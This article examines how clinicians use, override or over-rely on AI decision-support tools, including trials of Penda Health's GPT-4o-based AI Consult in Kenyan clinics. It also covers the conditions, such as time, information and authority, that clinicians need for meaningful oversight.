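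Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's ratings of its own explanations may be biased, and they plan to compare the formula's overrides with physicians' overrides in real time. Some of them did count errors in a later test of a trust formula for intensive care, described earlier.

### When clinicians reject good advice

Medication alerts are the most familiar example of neglect. Sutton and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 65% of hospital inpatients are exposed to at least one potentially harmful drug combination, so a program that warned about every such combination could interrupt doctors about most of their patients. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, report that clinicians override many medication warnings, and that studies have linked these overrides to a higher risk of prescribing errors and harm.

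Some overrides are still correct, as in the trial of redundant laboratory tests described in the first section. If all 300 cancelled tests were redundant, and so were about 81 of those that went ahead, the doctors' keep rate was 79%. But the figures don't show whether any patients needed the cancelled tests, so the catch rate is unknown.

The same doctors may both ignore a system and rely on it too much. Yang, Cheng and Kuo (2025), in *Qualitative study on physicians’ acceptance of a clinical decision support system*, interviewed 17 kidney specialists and trainees in Taiwan who used a rule-based program that recommended drug doses for anaemia in dialysis patients. All found it helpful, but they estimated they adopted only five to nine of every ten recommendations. Most had experienced alert fatigue and admitted that they might ignore the program.

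Some clinicians also admitted adopting the program's doses without re-evaluating the patient, particularly when busy. One said, "I just go with that and skip the hassle of figuring it out." Others thought they might not adjust a drug unless the program prompted them. An override rate of 10–50% could therefore come from clinicians who override doses after careful thought on quiet days but accept them unchecked when busy.

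In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their accuracy, but the AI's estimates did not on average, even though the AI alone did better than most of the radiologists. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident but reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

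The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the AI's judgement and their own as independent, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a result that is ten times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. If the two judgements are independent, the odds should rise to 10 to 4, or a 71% chance. If she gives the AI's result half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by only about 3.2 and arrives at 44%, so she may reject a correct finding. But if the AI's result was based on a faint shadow she had already considered, 71% would be too high.

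Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI. That favours an AI that either acts alone or defers to the radiologist over one that pre-fills an answer. But the radiologists got to know the AI only during the experiment, and they might have learned to use it better over several months.

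### An AI safety net in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. In 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which at first gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. An audit of 100 cases found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

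The next version took more initiative. Whenever a clinician finished a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, GPT-4o checked it in the background and returned one of three colours:

- Green meant that it had no concerns.
- Yellow meant moderate concerns, and the clinician could choose whether to read them.
- Red meant a safety-critical concern. A pop-up appeared, and she had to acknowledge it before continuing, but she could leave her decision unchanged.

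Penda set these levels by giving the model instructions and examples that combined how likely a problem was with how serious it was, rather than by using a calibrated confidence threshold. When the tool produced too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, Penda relaxed the rule for those alerts.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied the tool in nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave a random half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, it ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI.

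The study reports relative reductions in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error, which together imply roughly the following error rates.

| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 36% | 32% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 55% | 48% | 13% |

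Clinicians made fewer errors of every kind with the tool, but still made treatment errors in nearly half the visits. Part of the improvement may come from better notes rather than better care, because the tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps in the record and the physicians on the panel judged only what was written there. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the panel.

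To monitor whether clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. In the first month, this rate was only slightly lower for clinicians who saw the warnings than for those who didn't, so the compulsory pop-ups had changed few decisions. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with others'. The rate fell substantially, and the tool's effect grew.

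The left-in-red rate has the same weakness as an override rate. A clinician can lower it either by correcting a mistake or by following a wrong warning. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so most of the unresolved ones were probably neglected. Still, ranking clinicians by this rate discourages them from disagreeing when they have good reason to.

The tool also interrupted clinicians often, although it was meant to do so only for serious concerns. The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that it fell because clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them. Penda was also still adjusting the tool in the first month, which may explain part of the fall.

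According to iAfrica, two patients died during the study, and both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the tool's alerts. The clinicians may not have seen those alerts, because the tool ran silently for half of the staff. Fewer than 40% of patients answered follow-up calls. In those calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

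In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or unresolved symptoms.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports treatment failure in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without, a difference of about ten patients. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports 23% fewer failures with AI. The directions may differ because one figure is adjusted for differences between the groups, but both accounts describe the result as not statistically significant. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that a trial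 would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Clinicians with AI wrote better notes and treatment plans, according to physicians who didn't know which clinicians had used it. The trial found no evidence of harm, but it remains unknown whether the better plans improved patients' health.

### What does a clinician need to be in control?

A button for rejecting an AI's output is useful only if the clinician can tell when the output is wrong and can still do something about it.

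| Condition | What happens without it | How a hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She confirms the output without examining the case | Compare the time she spends with the time a careful review takes |
| Information | She misses what the AI missed | Check whether she can see the full record and the AI's missing data |
| Authority | She follows advice that she doubts | Ask whether staff face pressure to override less |
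| A reversible action | Her override comes too late | Measure how long she has before the action takes effect |
| Notice that the AI acted | She doesn't know there is anything to override | Ask staff which recent decisions the AI made |

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour. That leaves 10 to 12 minutes for each patient, including any time spent on the AI's advice. She finds the advice helpful about half the time. A yellow alert once prompted her to listen to a baby's heart. She heard a murmur that she says she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The alert would have done little good if she hadn't had time to examine him again.

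Extra information can help more than another look at the same data. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the clinical history helped radiologists more than the AI's estimates did. A physician reviewing a renewal in Utah would need the patient's latest blood test to notice a danger that the AI couldn't detect.

A clinician's authority to override the AI depends on how managers respond to overrides as well as on the rules. Article 26 requires the person overseeing the AI to have authority, but a clinician may not feel free to use it if her employer treats every override as a failure. Penda could reduce this risk by excluding justified overrides from its rankings, though someone would have to review overrides to decide which were justified.

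Some actions become hard to reverse before they are complete. Penda considered checking decisions when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing it. Penda therefore moved the checks earlier and cut the average response time to under three seconds. If an AI acts alone, a hospital could delay the action long enough for a clinician to cancel it, as in the transplant trial, where physicians could veto prescriptions.

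Notifying the clinician matters most when the AI acts alone, because she may never open the case. But if the drug-switch program sent her a pop-up for each of 800 automatic switches, she would soon ignore them. It could instead label the switches in the chart and send a daily list with the riskier drugs at the top. Article 26 requires hospitals to keep the AI's logs for at least six months, which helps them investigate an error but doesn't alert anyone in time to prevent it.

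### Does a nominal reviewer mainly take the blame?

LaRocco and colleagues warn that clinicians may become responsible by default for AI actions they can't meaningfully check. A physician who approves 500 renewals in an hour has about seven seconds for each. If one renewal harms a patient, the company and the hospital can point to her approval, although neither gave her time to examine the case. They also have less reason to improve the AI or reduce her workload if she carries most of the liability. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

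The case for keeping a reviewer is that even a weak one can prevent harm if she rarely rejects correct answers. If an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who catches 20% of the errors and accepts 99.9% of the correct outputs fixes 20 errors and introduces about one. She may also be the first to notice a new kind of failure, such as an update that doubles every dose. One clinician in LaRocco's survey said that handling refill requests helps prescribers track how often they see a patient and when a follow-up is due.

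These benefits depend on the reviewer examining the cases. At seven seconds each, she might notice a doubled dose but not a drug that has become unsafe because the patient's kidneys are failing. If a hospital can't give her more time, it would do better to have her review fewer cases properly and take responsibility itself for the rest. Removing her altogether would be reasonable only where the AI's results are at least as good without her, as the evidence may eventually show for some screening images.

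The clinicians in the survey accepted slightly more responsibility when they knew the AI was unsure, but LaRocco and colleagues didn't test whether this holds when clinicians have too little time to understand the case. Yu and colleagues recommend logging the AI's confidence, the threshold and the final decision. If the logs also recorded how much time the clinician had and what information she could see, an investigator could distinguish a careless approval from one that nobody in her position could have checked.
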